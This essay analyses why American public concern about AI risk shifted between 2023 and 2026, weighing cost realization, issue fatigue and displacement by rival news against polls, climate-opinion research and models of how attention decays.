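The table also shows that average support for the fee dropped by 8 points between 2021 and 2023, while the share who said climate change was happening barely moved. After that the two rose and fell together. Inflation is a likely cause of the first drop, as TIME (2023) suggested, but this could fit either cost realization or displacement, because economic trouble also gives people something else to worry about. Worry about climate change fell more than belief in it. The share of American voters who were at least somewhat concerned fell from 76 percent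 in 2021 to 67 percent in 2025, according to Morning Consult's *Americans Have Become Less Concerned About Climate Change*.

An Australian survey series comes closer to separating people who stop supporting the remedy from people who play down the problem. Since 2006, the Lowy Institute has asked Australians to choose among three statements (*Climate change*, 2026). The first calls for action now "even if this involves significant costs". The second calls for low-cost steps because the effects will be gradual. The third opposes any costly step until we are sure there is a problem.

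| | 2006 | 2010 | 2012 | 2014 | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, even at significant cost | 68% | 46% | 36% | 45% | 61% | 49% |
| Low-cost, gradual steps | 24% | 40% | 45% | 38% | 28% | 35% |
| Wait until sure | 7% | 13% | 18% | 15% | 10% | 16% |

Support for costly action fell by 32 points in six years. About two thirds of that loss went to the low-cost statement and one third to the statement that doubts the problem. So more people seem to have objected to the cost than come to doubt the problem, although the low-cost statement also presents the danger as a little less serious.

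The dates fit the cost explanation less well. The Australian government announced a carbon price in February 2011 and introduced it in July 2012, but 22 points of the 32-point fall in support had occurred by 2010. Australians had been arguing about an emissions trading scheme since 2008, so expected costs could explain the early fall, but so could the financial crisis, which struck in the same years. Support began to recover in 2013, while people were paying the carbon price. The cost explanation could still hold if the fear of a cost reduces support more than the cost itself does. In that case, public interest would be most at risk in the period before a law passes.

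### When AI remedies became expensive

AI remedies have spent nearly all their time in that early period. These episodes made their costs prominent in the United States:

- **April 2023:** Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the proposed six-month pause because it would benefit China.
- **7 February 2024:** State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down.
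- **August 2024:** OpenAI warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Several members of Congress opposed it too, including Nancy Pelosi. The legislature passed it at the end of the month.
- **29 September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, citing among other things the risk of curtailing innovation.
- **27 January 2025:** President Trump called DeepSeek's new model a wake-up call for American industry.
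- **11 February 2025:** Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.
- **May to July 2025:** Congress debated a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which supporters defended partly as a way to stay ahead of China. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.
- **March 2026:** Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) described AI spending as an engine of American growth, with four companies planning to spend a combined $650 billion.
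- **September and October 2026:** Leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown, and Trump objected that China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). On 29 September Trump announced that the industry would adopt voluntary safety measures in place of new federal rules.

Concern about extinction dropped by 7 points between the polls of November 2023 and December 2024, and the fight over SB 1047 took place in that interval. This is the strongest support for cost realization from the timing. The evidence from 2025 counts against it, because concern rose while senior politicians warned about the costs of regulation more often and more loudly. A proper comparison needs a measure of cost salience, such as a count of articles on what AI remedies would cost.

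Such a count would have to exclude the costs of AI itself. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that many Americans blame data centers for rising electricity prices, and that 72 percent would oppose a new one in their community, up from 65 percent in March 2026. Those costs give people a reason to want less AI, so they should push opinion in the opposite direction from the costs of a remedy.

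### AI polls that state a cost

Most Americans choose safety when a pollster mentions a cost. In late September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 percent favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9 percent were opposed. Given four options on the pace of development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

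Answers vary more when the cost is China taking the lead in AI. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reported in December 2025 that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) found that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed favored stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But in March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk. Forty-three percent chose letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, 33 percent chose strict regulation that might let China become the world leader, and 23 percent weren't sure. Safety still led, but by 10 points, compared with 77 in Quinnipiac's question.

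That whole difference can't be attributed to China, because Napolitan also wrote of "strict government regulations" where Quinnipiac wrote of independent standards, and it asked people to compare two risks, which is harder than approving of a rule. A survey can isolate the effect of a cost by asking half the respondents a question that mentions it and the other half the same question without it. None of the results quoted here comes from such a comparison. AP-NORC's carbon question is a good model, although every respondent saw some price. Factorial designs can simultaneously vary who bears the cost and how large it is.

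Most Americans also want the United States to lead in AI. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China, and in Gallup's survey, 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Gallup's respondents nevertheless preferred keeping safety rules even if development slowed. In AP-NORC's September 2026 survey, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China.

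Focus groups suggest that support for AI rules doesn't depend much on fear of catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes groups of liberals and conservatives who backed six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, but most of them responded by favoring a binding international agreement. Downs's sequence leaves out this possibility that people who notice a cost will look for a remedy that avoids it. Focus groups are small, so this evidence is only suggestive. YouGov's two polls of April 2023 also suggest that support is only loosely tied to fear, since support for a pause differed between the polls but concern about extinction did not.

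### Why high support is weak evidence

The 86 percent support for safety standards "even if" AI slows down does not rule out cost realization, because Quinnipiac's question named no amount and nobody who would have to pay. Most respondents may also see slower development as a benefit rather than a cost, since 77 percent of them had said that companies should slow down or stop. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent held that view in AP-NORC's poll, which mentioned no cost.

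A defender of cost realization can add that people routinely approve of remedies they have not yet had to pay for. Kramer concluded from the German case that surveys taken in advance underestimate opposition to climate policy. Support could also be very high in 2026 but lower than in 2023. And a person can support a rule without being interested in the subject.

These replies are good, but they make the hypothesis harder to defend. If Americans have still not faced a real cost in 2026, one can hardly have put them off in 2024. People were already discussing lost growth and a Chinese lead by then, but those costs are about as vague as "slows down AI development", and the defender has just argued that vague costs don't test anyone's commitment.

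The best argument for cost realization is probably Downs's example of cars, which Americans kept buying despite the smog. By 2024 many people were using chatbots for work or study, so slowing AI down would have meant giving up something they liked, or at least waiting for a better version. Adults under 30, who use AI more than older people, also had the largest recorded fall in concern about extinction. But people who use a chatbot every day may find AI less frightening simply because they are used to it. Cost realization requires them to have thought about what they would lose, and no known poll from those years asked about that.

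## Fatigue

Fatigue is a simpler explanation than cost realization, because it requires only that people hear similar warnings too often. Over ten weeks in spring 2023, Americans could read the open letter calling for a pause, Geoffrey Hinton's reasons for leaving Google and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The warnings had much the same content, and no disaster followed. When Hinton repeated his warning in October 2024, after winning the Nobel Prize in Physics, the message was hardly new. Two months later, concern about extinction was at its lowest recorded level.

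Research on repetition makes this account plausible. *Examining Avoidance of Ongoing Political Issues in the News* (Gurr and Metag, 2021) reviews studies of advertisements and health messages in which a new message interests people at first but bores or annoys them after enough repetitions. Warnings of extinction may be especially prone to this because reporters have little to add about a predicted catastrophe until it happens, whereas a war produces new events every day.

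This is a good reason to expect fatigue, but the decline could also be ordinary decay.

### Ordinary decay and fatigue

The difference between ordinary decay and fatigue is clearest in a formula that adds up the responses to a series of events:

A(t) = b + h₁D(t − t₁) + h₂D(t − t₂) + …

A(t) is attention at time t, and b is its background level. The first event, at time t₁, raises attention by h₁, and D is the fraction of that rise left after a given time. Ordinary decay is the fall in D over time. Fatigue is a fall in h from one event to the next equally important one.

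A single event has only one h, so the curve that follows it contains no information about fatigue, however steeply it falls. Several events aren't enough on their own either. Suppose three warnings, two months apart, produce peaks of 100, 60 and 36 articles a day. Editors and readers may have responded 40 percent less to each further warning, which would be fatigue. Or the later warnings may have been less newsworthy, perhaps because fewer famous people signed them, in which case ordinary decay accounts for the whole curve. To tell which happened, a researcher needs a measure of each event's importance that doesn't depend on how much coverage it got.

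Responses can also shrink without any weariness. Someone who looked up "AI extinction" in March 2023 had no need to look it up again in May. In surveys, the first warning alarms the people who are easiest to alarm, leaving fewer for the second to persuade. Earlier exposure causes both effects, so they technically meet the definition of fatigue.

### How attention fades after one event

The simplest model of D is exponential decay, in which attention loses the same fraction of what remains every day:

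D(t) = e^(−λt)

Here λ is the rate of loss, and half the attention is gone after about 0.69 ÷ λ days. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (Igarashi, Okada and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research that found this pattern in daily views of Wikipedia articles about aviation accidents. But attention usually has a long tail, which a single exponential doesn't capture.

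The two-speed model of Candia and colleagues (2019), one of several that Igarashi and colleagues compared with their own, adds a slower stream of attention. People talk about something new, and they also leave records of it. Talk dies away at rate p and turns into records at rate r, while the attention that records attract fades at a lower rate, q. Starting from an initial level N, total attention is

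S(t) = N ÷ (p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + re^(−qt)]

Candia's group fitted this curve to citations of about 485,000 physics papers and 1.7 million American patents, and to the online popularity of songs, films and athletes of different ages. The phase dominated by talk lasted about 5.6 years for music and 20 to 30 years for biographies. Attention to news fades far faster, although it might still follow the same curve.

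Igarashi and colleagues worked on a daily scale. They followed views of English Wikipedia articles for 300 days after 8,921 events, nearly all of them deaths of notable people, with some earthquakes, aviation accidents, mass murders and terrorist attacks. Their formula combines a fast exponential with a slow power law:

S(t) = C₁e^(−βt) + C₂t^(−α)

The slow part overtook the fast part after 10 or 11 days in every category. The median values for terrorist attacks (β = 0.43, α = 0.33 and a switch on day 11) give a rough typical curve. If attention is 100 on the day after the peak, it drops to about 65 on day 2, 43 on day 3 and 9 on day 7, and is below 3 by day 11. After that it almost levels off, at about 1 on day 30 and 0.4 on day 300. A pure exponential with the same β would be practically at zero by day 30.

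News coverage fades in a similar way. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) models average mentions of 2,362 public figures after their deaths as a fading power law plus a constant for the attention they would get anyway. In the news, the fading part was smaller than the constant after 14 days. The number of articles about AI risk could therefore fall to less than half its peak within a month of a warning without any fatigue. Concern about AI risk had hardly fallen by November 2023, so it clearly didn't follow a curve like this.

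Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and Collective Attention*, made declining novelty an explicit part of their model. They studied Digg, a website where users voted for news stories. If N_t is the number of votes that a story has after t minutes, then

N_t = (1 + r_t X_t)N_(t−1)

X_t is a random growth rate, which is positive because votes attract more votes. The novelty factor r_t starts at 1 and falls towards zero, so the story grows by a smaller and smaller fraction. In 1,110 stories that Wu and Huberman tracked minute by minute, r_t fell roughly as e^(−0.4t^0.4), slower than an exponential but faster than a power law. They calculated that half of a story's total novelty was used up after 69 minutes.

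"Novelty and Collective Attention" uses "habituation" to mean the loss of novelty within a single story, whereas fatigue would build up across stories. In its model, every new story starts with a novelty factor of r = 1, even if it is the tenth on the same subject that week. The model would need some carry-over between stories to represent fatigue. The measured r_t also includes some displacement, because newer stories pushed older ones off Digg's front page.

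Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, linked the speed of decay to the way a burst of attention begins. In their model, people react to a stimulus after delays of very different lengths, and each person who watches a video may lead others to watch it. They tested the model on eight months of daily views for nearly 5 million YouTube videos, of which about a tenth had bursts that it could describe. A single parameter, θ, which they estimated at 0.4, sets the rate of decay in all three classes:

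| How the burst begins | Attention after t days | Share of day-1 attention left on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Suddenly, and few people pass it on | 1/t^(1+θ) = 1/t^1.4 | 4% |
| Suddenly, and many people pass it on | 1/t^(1−θ) = 1/t^0.6 | 25% |
| Gradually, by word of mouth | 1/t^(1−2θ) = 1/t^0.2 | 63% |

Crane and Sornette sorted the videos by the share of views that fell on the busiest day. This guarantees part of the result, because a video with nearly all its views on one day must have lost its audience fast. The videos that faded most slowly had also built up the most before their peak, which is better evidence for the model.

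If attention to AI warnings fades the way attention to videos does, two warnings can fade at different speeds without any fatigue, because an open letter arrives suddenly while a summit announced months ahead has time to build interest. Fatigue could appear in this model as each viewer passing a warning on to fewer people, but viewers would also pass a duller warning on to fewer people.

The shape of a curve is weak evidence of which process produced it. For terrorist attacks, Igarashi and colleagues fitted four formulas based on different ideas, and all four explained similar median shares of the variation, from 73 to 76 percent.

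### Measuring fatigue in individuals

Researchers can't identify weariness from curves, so some have asked people about it directly. Kuhlmann, Schumann and Wolling (2014), in *„Ich will davon nichts mehr sehen und hören!“* ("I don't want to see or hear any more about it!"), began with 13 interviews in Germany. All the interviewees could name news topics they had become sick of, and one complained of seeing the same pictures of the Fukushima nuclear disaster over and over. In a survey of 366 people in August 2012, 51 percent named such a topic from recent months, and another 9 percent one from recent years. The euro crisis and a scandal involving the German president each made up about a fifth of the answers.

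The survey also used rating scales for the topic, the coverage and the ways people avoided it. Changing the channel was more common than switching off the television or leaving the room. People with a moderate interest in politics made up 38 percent of those who named a topic but only 21 percent of those who didn't. Kuhlmann and colleagues had expected a pattern like this, since people with no interest in politics rarely follow a topic long enough to tire of it. The 60 percent total shows that fatigue is common, but respondents could pick any topic, so the share tired of any particular topic must be much smaller. The evidence also comes from a single survey, which used a sample recruited by students and relied on people's memory of having once been interested.

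*Negative effects of long-lasting media attention to public issues on recipients* (Gurr, Schumann and Metag, 2022) defines issue fatigue as a state in which people put less effort into following an issue, feel overloaded with information about it, and become increasingly bored, annoyed and angry. Gurr and Metag (2021) measured most of this by asking Swiss respondents to rate nine statements about Brexit, such as "This issue gets on my nerves", from 1 to 5. The survey had three waves between April and June 2019, with 1,338 people in the first and 800 in the last.

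Gurr and Metag compared each person with the same person in other waves, so stable traits such as education or temperament cancelled out. When someone's fatigue rose by one point, their avoidance of Brexit stories when choosing what to read or watch rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their tendency to stop or drift off during a story rose by 0.21 points. Both effects are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are modest. The models explained only 4.6 and 1.7 percent of the changes in these two kinds of avoidance. Fatigue had no clear effect on whether people avoided talking about Brexit.

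The direction of cause is less certain than these results suggest, because each wave measured fatigue and avoidance at the same time. People may have felt less involved because they had stopped reading. Three of the nine statements are also about whether the person follows the issue closely and wants to know more, so somebody who had never cared about Brexit would score as partly fatigued.

The average fatigue score was 2.71, 2.70 and 2.71 in the three waves, so fatigue among the Swiss didn't visibly increase over two months of heavy coverage. More fatigued people were more likely to leave the panel after the first wave, which may hide some increase.

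A follow-up study, *What Leads to Audience Issue Fatigue?* (Gurr and Metag, 2023), tested the theory's claim that exposure causes fatigue. Gurr and Metag coded 1,275 news reports about Brexit from 36 Swiss outlets and matched them to what 636 members of the panel had read and watched. People who had encountered more reports were no more fatigued than others. Fatigue was slightly higher among people whose news contained more repeated information, more complexity or more talk of political tactics, with an effect of 0.04 standard deviations in each case. These three measures were so closely correlated that Gurr and Metag had to test them separately, so the results may reflect a single effect.

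This evidence counts against the fatigue hypothesis but doesn't refute it. Brexit had been in the news since 2016, and people who tired of it earlier may already have been avoiding it, which would hide the effect of exposure. The study also left out social media. But if repetition matters more than quantity, a large amount of varied AI news should tire people less than a few nearly identical warnings.

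### Lessons from pandemic fatigue

Studies of the COVID-19 pandemic had much larger samples. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* (Lilleholt, Zettler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany and found that those with more pandemic fatigue followed health advice less. In an experiment with 1,584 people, making participants feel less motivated also lowered their intention to follow the advice. The scale's six statements cover weariness with both protective behaviour and information. One of the statements about information, quoted in *Pandemic Fatigue and Anxiety Sensitivity as Associated Factors With Posttraumatic Stress Symptoms*, is "I am sick of hearing about COVID-19."

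Individual fatigue did not always reduce support or compliance across the population. A Dutch study of 20,475 people, *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, covered six periods between December 2020 and March 2022. Support for most measures rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of the rules, while compliance was mostly stable. If fatigue had been the main influence, support should have kept falling even when the disease got worse. In Israel, *Adhering to COVID-19 health guidelines* predicted that compliance would fall over five months but found no decrease.

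Results from elsewhere are mixed. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* reviews earlier studies and reports that support for social distancing in the United States fell between April and June 2020, then was stable until November. It also describes a German experiment in which the length of a lockdown reduced public acceptance more than its strictness did.

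Even a clear decline can have more than one explanation. Pregnant women and new mothers in Sweden took fewer precautions as the pandemic went on. *Adherence to infection prevention measures and vaccine uptake among pregnant women* notes that they could have been tired, or that vaccination could have made precautions seem less necessary. Fatigue alone would not easily explain why their use of face masks increased over the same period, even though Sweden did not officially recommend them.

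Only part of the research on pandemic fatigue applies to AI. People who are tired of lockdowns have lost company and income because of them, so pandemic fatigue includes some cost realization. The public has had to do or give up almost nothing because of warnings about AI, so only the findings on weariness with information apply.

### Is there direct evidence of AI fatigue?

Hungarian Conservative's *AI Fatigue* comes closest to claiming fatigue directly. It reports on a 2025 survey of people aged 15 to 39 in the United States and Hungary, in which 76 percent of the Americans and 88 percent of the Hungarians said that people talked about AI much more than five years earlier. Only 37 percent of the Americans and 21 percent of the Hungarians wanted more discussion of it. The article interprets this as a sign that people may have grown tired of AI.

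But not wanting more discussion of AI is different from being tired of it. A young person who thinks AI already gets about the right amount of discussion would give the same answer as someone who is tired of the topic or someone who was never interested. The topic people hear about most is also the one that least needs further discussion. The Hungarians noticed more talk about AI and wanted less of it than the Americans, which is consistent with fatigue, but two countries are far too few for this comparison. The survey was also about AI in general, so it can't show whether people are tired of warnings about AI risk.

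Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction "have not produced sustained mobilization", despite the open letter of March 2023, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

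In October 2025, they also asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages about AI, four at a time, choosing the most and least compelling in each set. Of the six themes, jobs and children did best and existential risk did worst. This method only ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked message could still be fairly persuasive.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weak response to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor intuition for exponential growth and the lack of any link to personal experience, none of which requires fatigue. All three would weaken the response to the first warning as much as to the tenth. A response that was small from the start suggests low interest rather than fatigue, which requires a decline from a larger response. The message test didn't measure how many warnings each person had already heard, so it can't detect such a decline.

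The search data are slightly less conclusive than they look. If the chart was scaled to its highest point, as Google Trends charts are, the 2025 surge could hide a real decline across the earlier, smaller peaks. But the surge came after nearly three years of heavy coverage, which counts against a general weariness with AI. Trippenbach and colleagues also describe concern about losing control of AI as steady at around 60 percent across various polls. That fits poorly with the fall from 67 to 36 percent attributed to the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work.

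### What would refute fatigue

Researchers can use fatigue to explain any change in attention after the fact. They can attribute a decline to tiredness, and a recovery to rest or an unusually dramatic event. To make the hypothesis testable, they have to decide beforehand which warnings are comparable, how to measure exposure and how long fatigue lasts.

The fatigue explanation would be false if several comparable warnings came in quick succession and the later ones got as much attention as the first. It would also be false if attention fell just as much among people who had heard almost nothing about AI risk as among those who followed it closely, because people who had heard so little would have had nothing to tire of. A decline concentrated among close followers would support the explanation, unless it happened only because their attention started higher and drifted back towards the average.

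Whether fatigue should wear off depends on its cause. In laboratory studies of habituation, a response weakened by repetition usually returns, at least in part, after a break from the stimulus. Boredom with AI warnings should therefore fade after a quiet period. But people may have stopped believing the warnings because the predicted harm never came. In that case, a quiet period would not restore their belief, and only visible harm or a more credible warning would be likely to do so.

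A simple model shows how far apart these predictions are. Let the response to a warning be

h = s × 0.7^E

where s is the response from people who have heard no earlier warnings and E is the number of earlier warnings that still affect them. Each one cuts the response by 30 percent, an arbitrary figure chosen for illustration. After three warnings in quick succession, the fourth gets 34 percent of the full response. If half of the accumulated exposure wears off every six months, a year of quiet reduces E from 3 to 0.75, and the next warning gets 77 percent. If exposure never wears off, the figure stays at 34 percent.

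The choice of recovery time is important because concern about AI risk rose in 2025 and 2026. If defenders of the fatigue explanation choose it after seeing the data, they can attribute any revival to rest.

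## Displacement

People can stop following AI risk without changing their minds about it. Someone who believed the warnings of 2023 and had no objection to the remedies might have read less about AI after Hamas attacked Israel that October, because they were reading about the war instead. The war in Gaza and then the American presidential campaign dominated the news for much of the next year. Concern about extinction from AI was at its lowest recorded level three weeks after the election.

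Displacement requires only that a more urgent issue come along, whereas cost realization requires people to work out what they would lose, and fatigue requires them to have heard many warnings. Displacement also makes a revival easy to understand, since attention can return when the rival issue fades. Part of the explanation follows almost directly from the limited space on a front page or in a news bulletin.

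### Limited news space

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, treated public attention as a scarce resource. The media and other arenas of public debate have a finite "carrying capacity", so people promoting a problem have to win space from other problems and then keep their own dramatic enough to hold it. In this model, a problem can decline at any point if a stronger competitor appears, whereas in Downs's cycle it declines after passing through earlier stages.

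Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, gave rough figures for the limits on news space and public attention. An American network newscast ran for about 22 minutes without commercials, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of *The New York Times* usually carried about eight. Cable channels and specialist magazines had added space, but Zhu doubted that audiences could follow more issues. Even when surveys let people name as many important issues as they liked, they named no more than four or five on average.

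Zhu then wrote the competition as an equation for the weekly change in an issue's salience:

ΔP = b(MQ₁ + MQ₂ + …) − c(N₁P + N₂P + …)

P is the percentage of people who name the main issue as the most important problem, and M is the number of news stories about it. Q₁ and N₁ are the same quantities for a rival issue, Q₂ and N₂ for another, and so on, all from the week before. Coverage of the main issue leads people who had named a rival to switch to it, at a rate b, while coverage of the rivals leads people to switch away from it, at a rate c.

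Suppose that 10 percent of people name AI and 30 percent name a war, that AI gets 2 stories a week and the war gets 20, and that b and c are both 0.001, a value invented for this example. AI gains 0.06 percentage points from the war and loses 0.2 to it, a net loss of 0.14. If only 1 percent had named AI, it would still gain 0.06 but lose only 0.02. Displacement can therefore take little salience from an issue that few people name. This limits its effect on AI in this kind of ranking, since even in 2026 only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two top issues.

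Zhu tested the model on American news and public opinion about the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession over 48 weeks, from June 1990 to April 1991. The deficit and the war competed as expected. Deficit news drew people away from the war around the government shutdown of October 1990, and war news drew people away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as fighting approached. But news about either subject increased the share of people who named the recession. Zhu attributed this to reporters often speculating about damage to the economy when they covered the deficit or the war.

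The statistics look more certain than they should. Zhu had only 16 polls and filled in the missing weeks by drawing straight lines between them, which added observations but no information. The three issues also made up just 40 percent of the public's answers, as Zhu acknowledged, so the model left out most of the competition. The exception for the recession still shows how a big story can draw attention to another issue. For example, news of an economic shock could make people think more about AI and jobs.

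### Limited capacity for worry

A separate theory is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so as they worry more about one risk, they worry less about others. Weber (2006) called this the "finite pool of worry" in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*.

Weber's main evidence is an experiment with Argentine farmers, who made planting decisions in two scenarios and rated four worries from 0 to 10. The second scenario added a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. The farmers then worried more about the climate but less about politics, although the political situation had not changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47.

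This is suggestive, but Weber reports the decrease only for politics, not for the other two worries, crop prices and supply prices. People who rate several worries side by side may also treat the task as a ranking, and lower one rating to show that another worry has become more important.

The best real-world case of displacement comes from the financial crisis. The share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem was 47 percent in both 2006 and April 2008, but fell to 35 percent by October 2009. *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?* (Weber, 2010) attributes the fall to worry about the economy and unemployment. However, the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap carbon emissions in June 2009, after a long argument about what it would cost households. Cost realization therefore also predicts a fall in this period, and the polls from April 2008 and October 2009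 can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Attention can be limited even if worry is not. The shares of a newspaper's articles on each subject add up to 100 percent, so if one share rises, at least one other must fall. Worry ratings have no fixed total. A nurse who read nothing about the climate in April 2020 could still have told a pollster that it worried her very much. The finite pool of worry is the additional claim that people's worries behave as if they did have a fixed total, and it needs separate evidence.

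### What the pandemic did to climate change

COVID-19 provided that evidence, because it was an enormous rival issue that arrived suddenly and for reasons unrelated to news about the climate.

*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into lockdown. The average answer did not change significantly on three of four questions about how serious climate change was. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", it fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Respondents became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and caused by humans. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

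Attention, by contrast, fell. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million tweets sent from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent between March and August 2020, and every month in the later period had a lower share than any month in the earlier one. Growth in the total number of tweets could explain this drop only if the total had more than doubled.

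The survey has two weaknesses as a test of worry. It asked people how serious the problem was, a less emotional question than how worried they felt. The waves were also 14 months apart, so the school strikes and the Australian wildfires could have raised concern before the pandemic lowered it again. Evensen and colleagues checked whether people who had heard of such events changed their views more than others, and found no significant link.

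*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) studies worry and attention directly in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. A poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), describes daily data from six cities between December 2019 and August 2020, including about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person's worry about COVID-19 rose, their worry about climate change tended to rise too. The pattern was the same for terrorism, with less attention and more worry.

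Worry seemed to spread from one threat to another. The result may overstate this spread, since someone having a bad week is likely to report more worry about everything, and a general change of mood could hide a small trade-off between particular worries. But a strong finite-pool effect should still have been visible. The poster also found that attention to the economy and unemployment rose along with attention to COVID-19, much as attention to the recession rose with war news in Zhu's data.

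*COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (Smirnov and Hsieh, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion from tweets alone. It compared the daily number of tweets mentioning "climate change" with COVID-19 cases and deaths from 2019 to 2021, controlling for media coverage, natural disasters and political events. More cases and deaths were associated with fewer climate tweets, and the remaining tweets contained less fear and anger. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) gives the yearly totals as about 8 million in 2019, 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021. Because these are raw counts, not shares of all tweets, Twitter's growth in users does not explain the decline.

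The word "concern" in that headline goes beyond the data, because Smirnov and Hsieh measured attention, through what people chose to write. The drop in fear and anger comes closer to measuring worry, but it could arise without anyone becoming less worried. If the most anxious people switched from tweeting about the climate to tweeting about the virus, the remaining climate tweets would be calmer on average. A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025), found that the link between COVID-19 and calmer climate tweets was strongest in 2020 and weakened in 2021 and 2022. So even if a finite pool of worry explains the link, the rival issue's effect weakened over time.

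Attention displaced by a rival issue can return quickly. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) used records of all the links that Americans shared on Facebook. On a typical day before 24 March 2020, 0.25 percent of these links mentioned climate change or global warming. Over the next four and a half months the figure was 0.05 percent, a fall of 80 percent, and the raw number of climate links fell similarly. Sharing rebounded in the autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, although the pandemic was far from over. A rival issue apparently holds attention down only until the older issue produces dramatic events of its own.

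Across these studies, attention to climate change fell sharply, while concern held steady or rose in the studies that measured it. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's mental health, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed and cites work in which worry about the climate decreased during armed conflicts. Still, the pandemic studies are large and give little reason to expect that a war or an election alone would make people less worried about AI.

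Displacement could still explain a decline in concern about AI, because none of the pandemic studies tested a worry as new as AI extinction was to most people in 2023. By 2020 the British had been hearing about climate change for decades, and Evensen and colleagues suggest that it had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. People may need regular reminders to stay worried about something new, and if other stories crowd out those reminders, concern could fade some months after attention does.

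### The main rival issues, 2023 to 2026

These events and issues competed with AI risk for Americans' attention:

- **From February 2022:** Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine started a war that was in its second year when the AI warnings of spring 2023 appeared.
- **2023:** Inflation was falling but still prominent. Consumer prices were 6.4 percent higher in January than a year earlier, and 3.4 percent higher in December.
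- **March 2023:** Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March, and a grand jury indicted Donald Trump on 30 March.
- **7 October 2023:** Hamas attacked Israel, and the war in Gaza began.
- **June to November 2024:** Joe Biden performed badly in a debate with Trump on 27 June, a gunman wounded Trump on 13 July, and Biden left the race on 21 July. Trump won the election on 5 November.
- **2 April 2025:** Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country, and share prices plunged.
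- **13–24 June 2025:** Israel and Iran fought a war, in which the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.
- **1 October–12 November 2025:** The federal government shut down for 43 days.
- **From about the end of February 2026:** The United States was in a new conflict with Iran, which was entering its fifth week when Fox News published its March poll. Gas prices were a leading worry.
- **3 November 2026:** Americans voted in the midterm elections.

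This list, like the list of AI shocks, favours events that drew heavy coverage, but it can be roughly compared with the YouGov polls on extinction. Concern fell 7 points between November 2023 and December 2024, which fits displacement well because that period included most of the first year of the Gaza war and the whole presidential election year.

The other polls fit displacement badly. In April 2023, four days after the first indictment of a former president, 46 percent were concerned about extinction from AI. The share was 43 percent in November 2023, six weeks into the war in Gaza, and again at the end of June 2025, less than a week after the ceasefire between Israel and Iran. It was 45 percent in spring 2026, during the new conflict. If prominent rival issues directly reduced concern about AI, at least some of those figures should have been low.

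This objection doesn't apply if displacement works slowly, because concern would then depend on a year of missing reminders rather than the news in the week of the poll. But it would be hard to argue that 2025 was quieter than 2024, and concern rose in 2025. Displacement can explain that rise only if AI produced bigger news of its own that year, as wildfires did for climate change in autumn 2020. That may be right, but then the list of rival issues can't explain the recovery without a matching count of AI stories.

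### Why a low rank is not evidence of displacement

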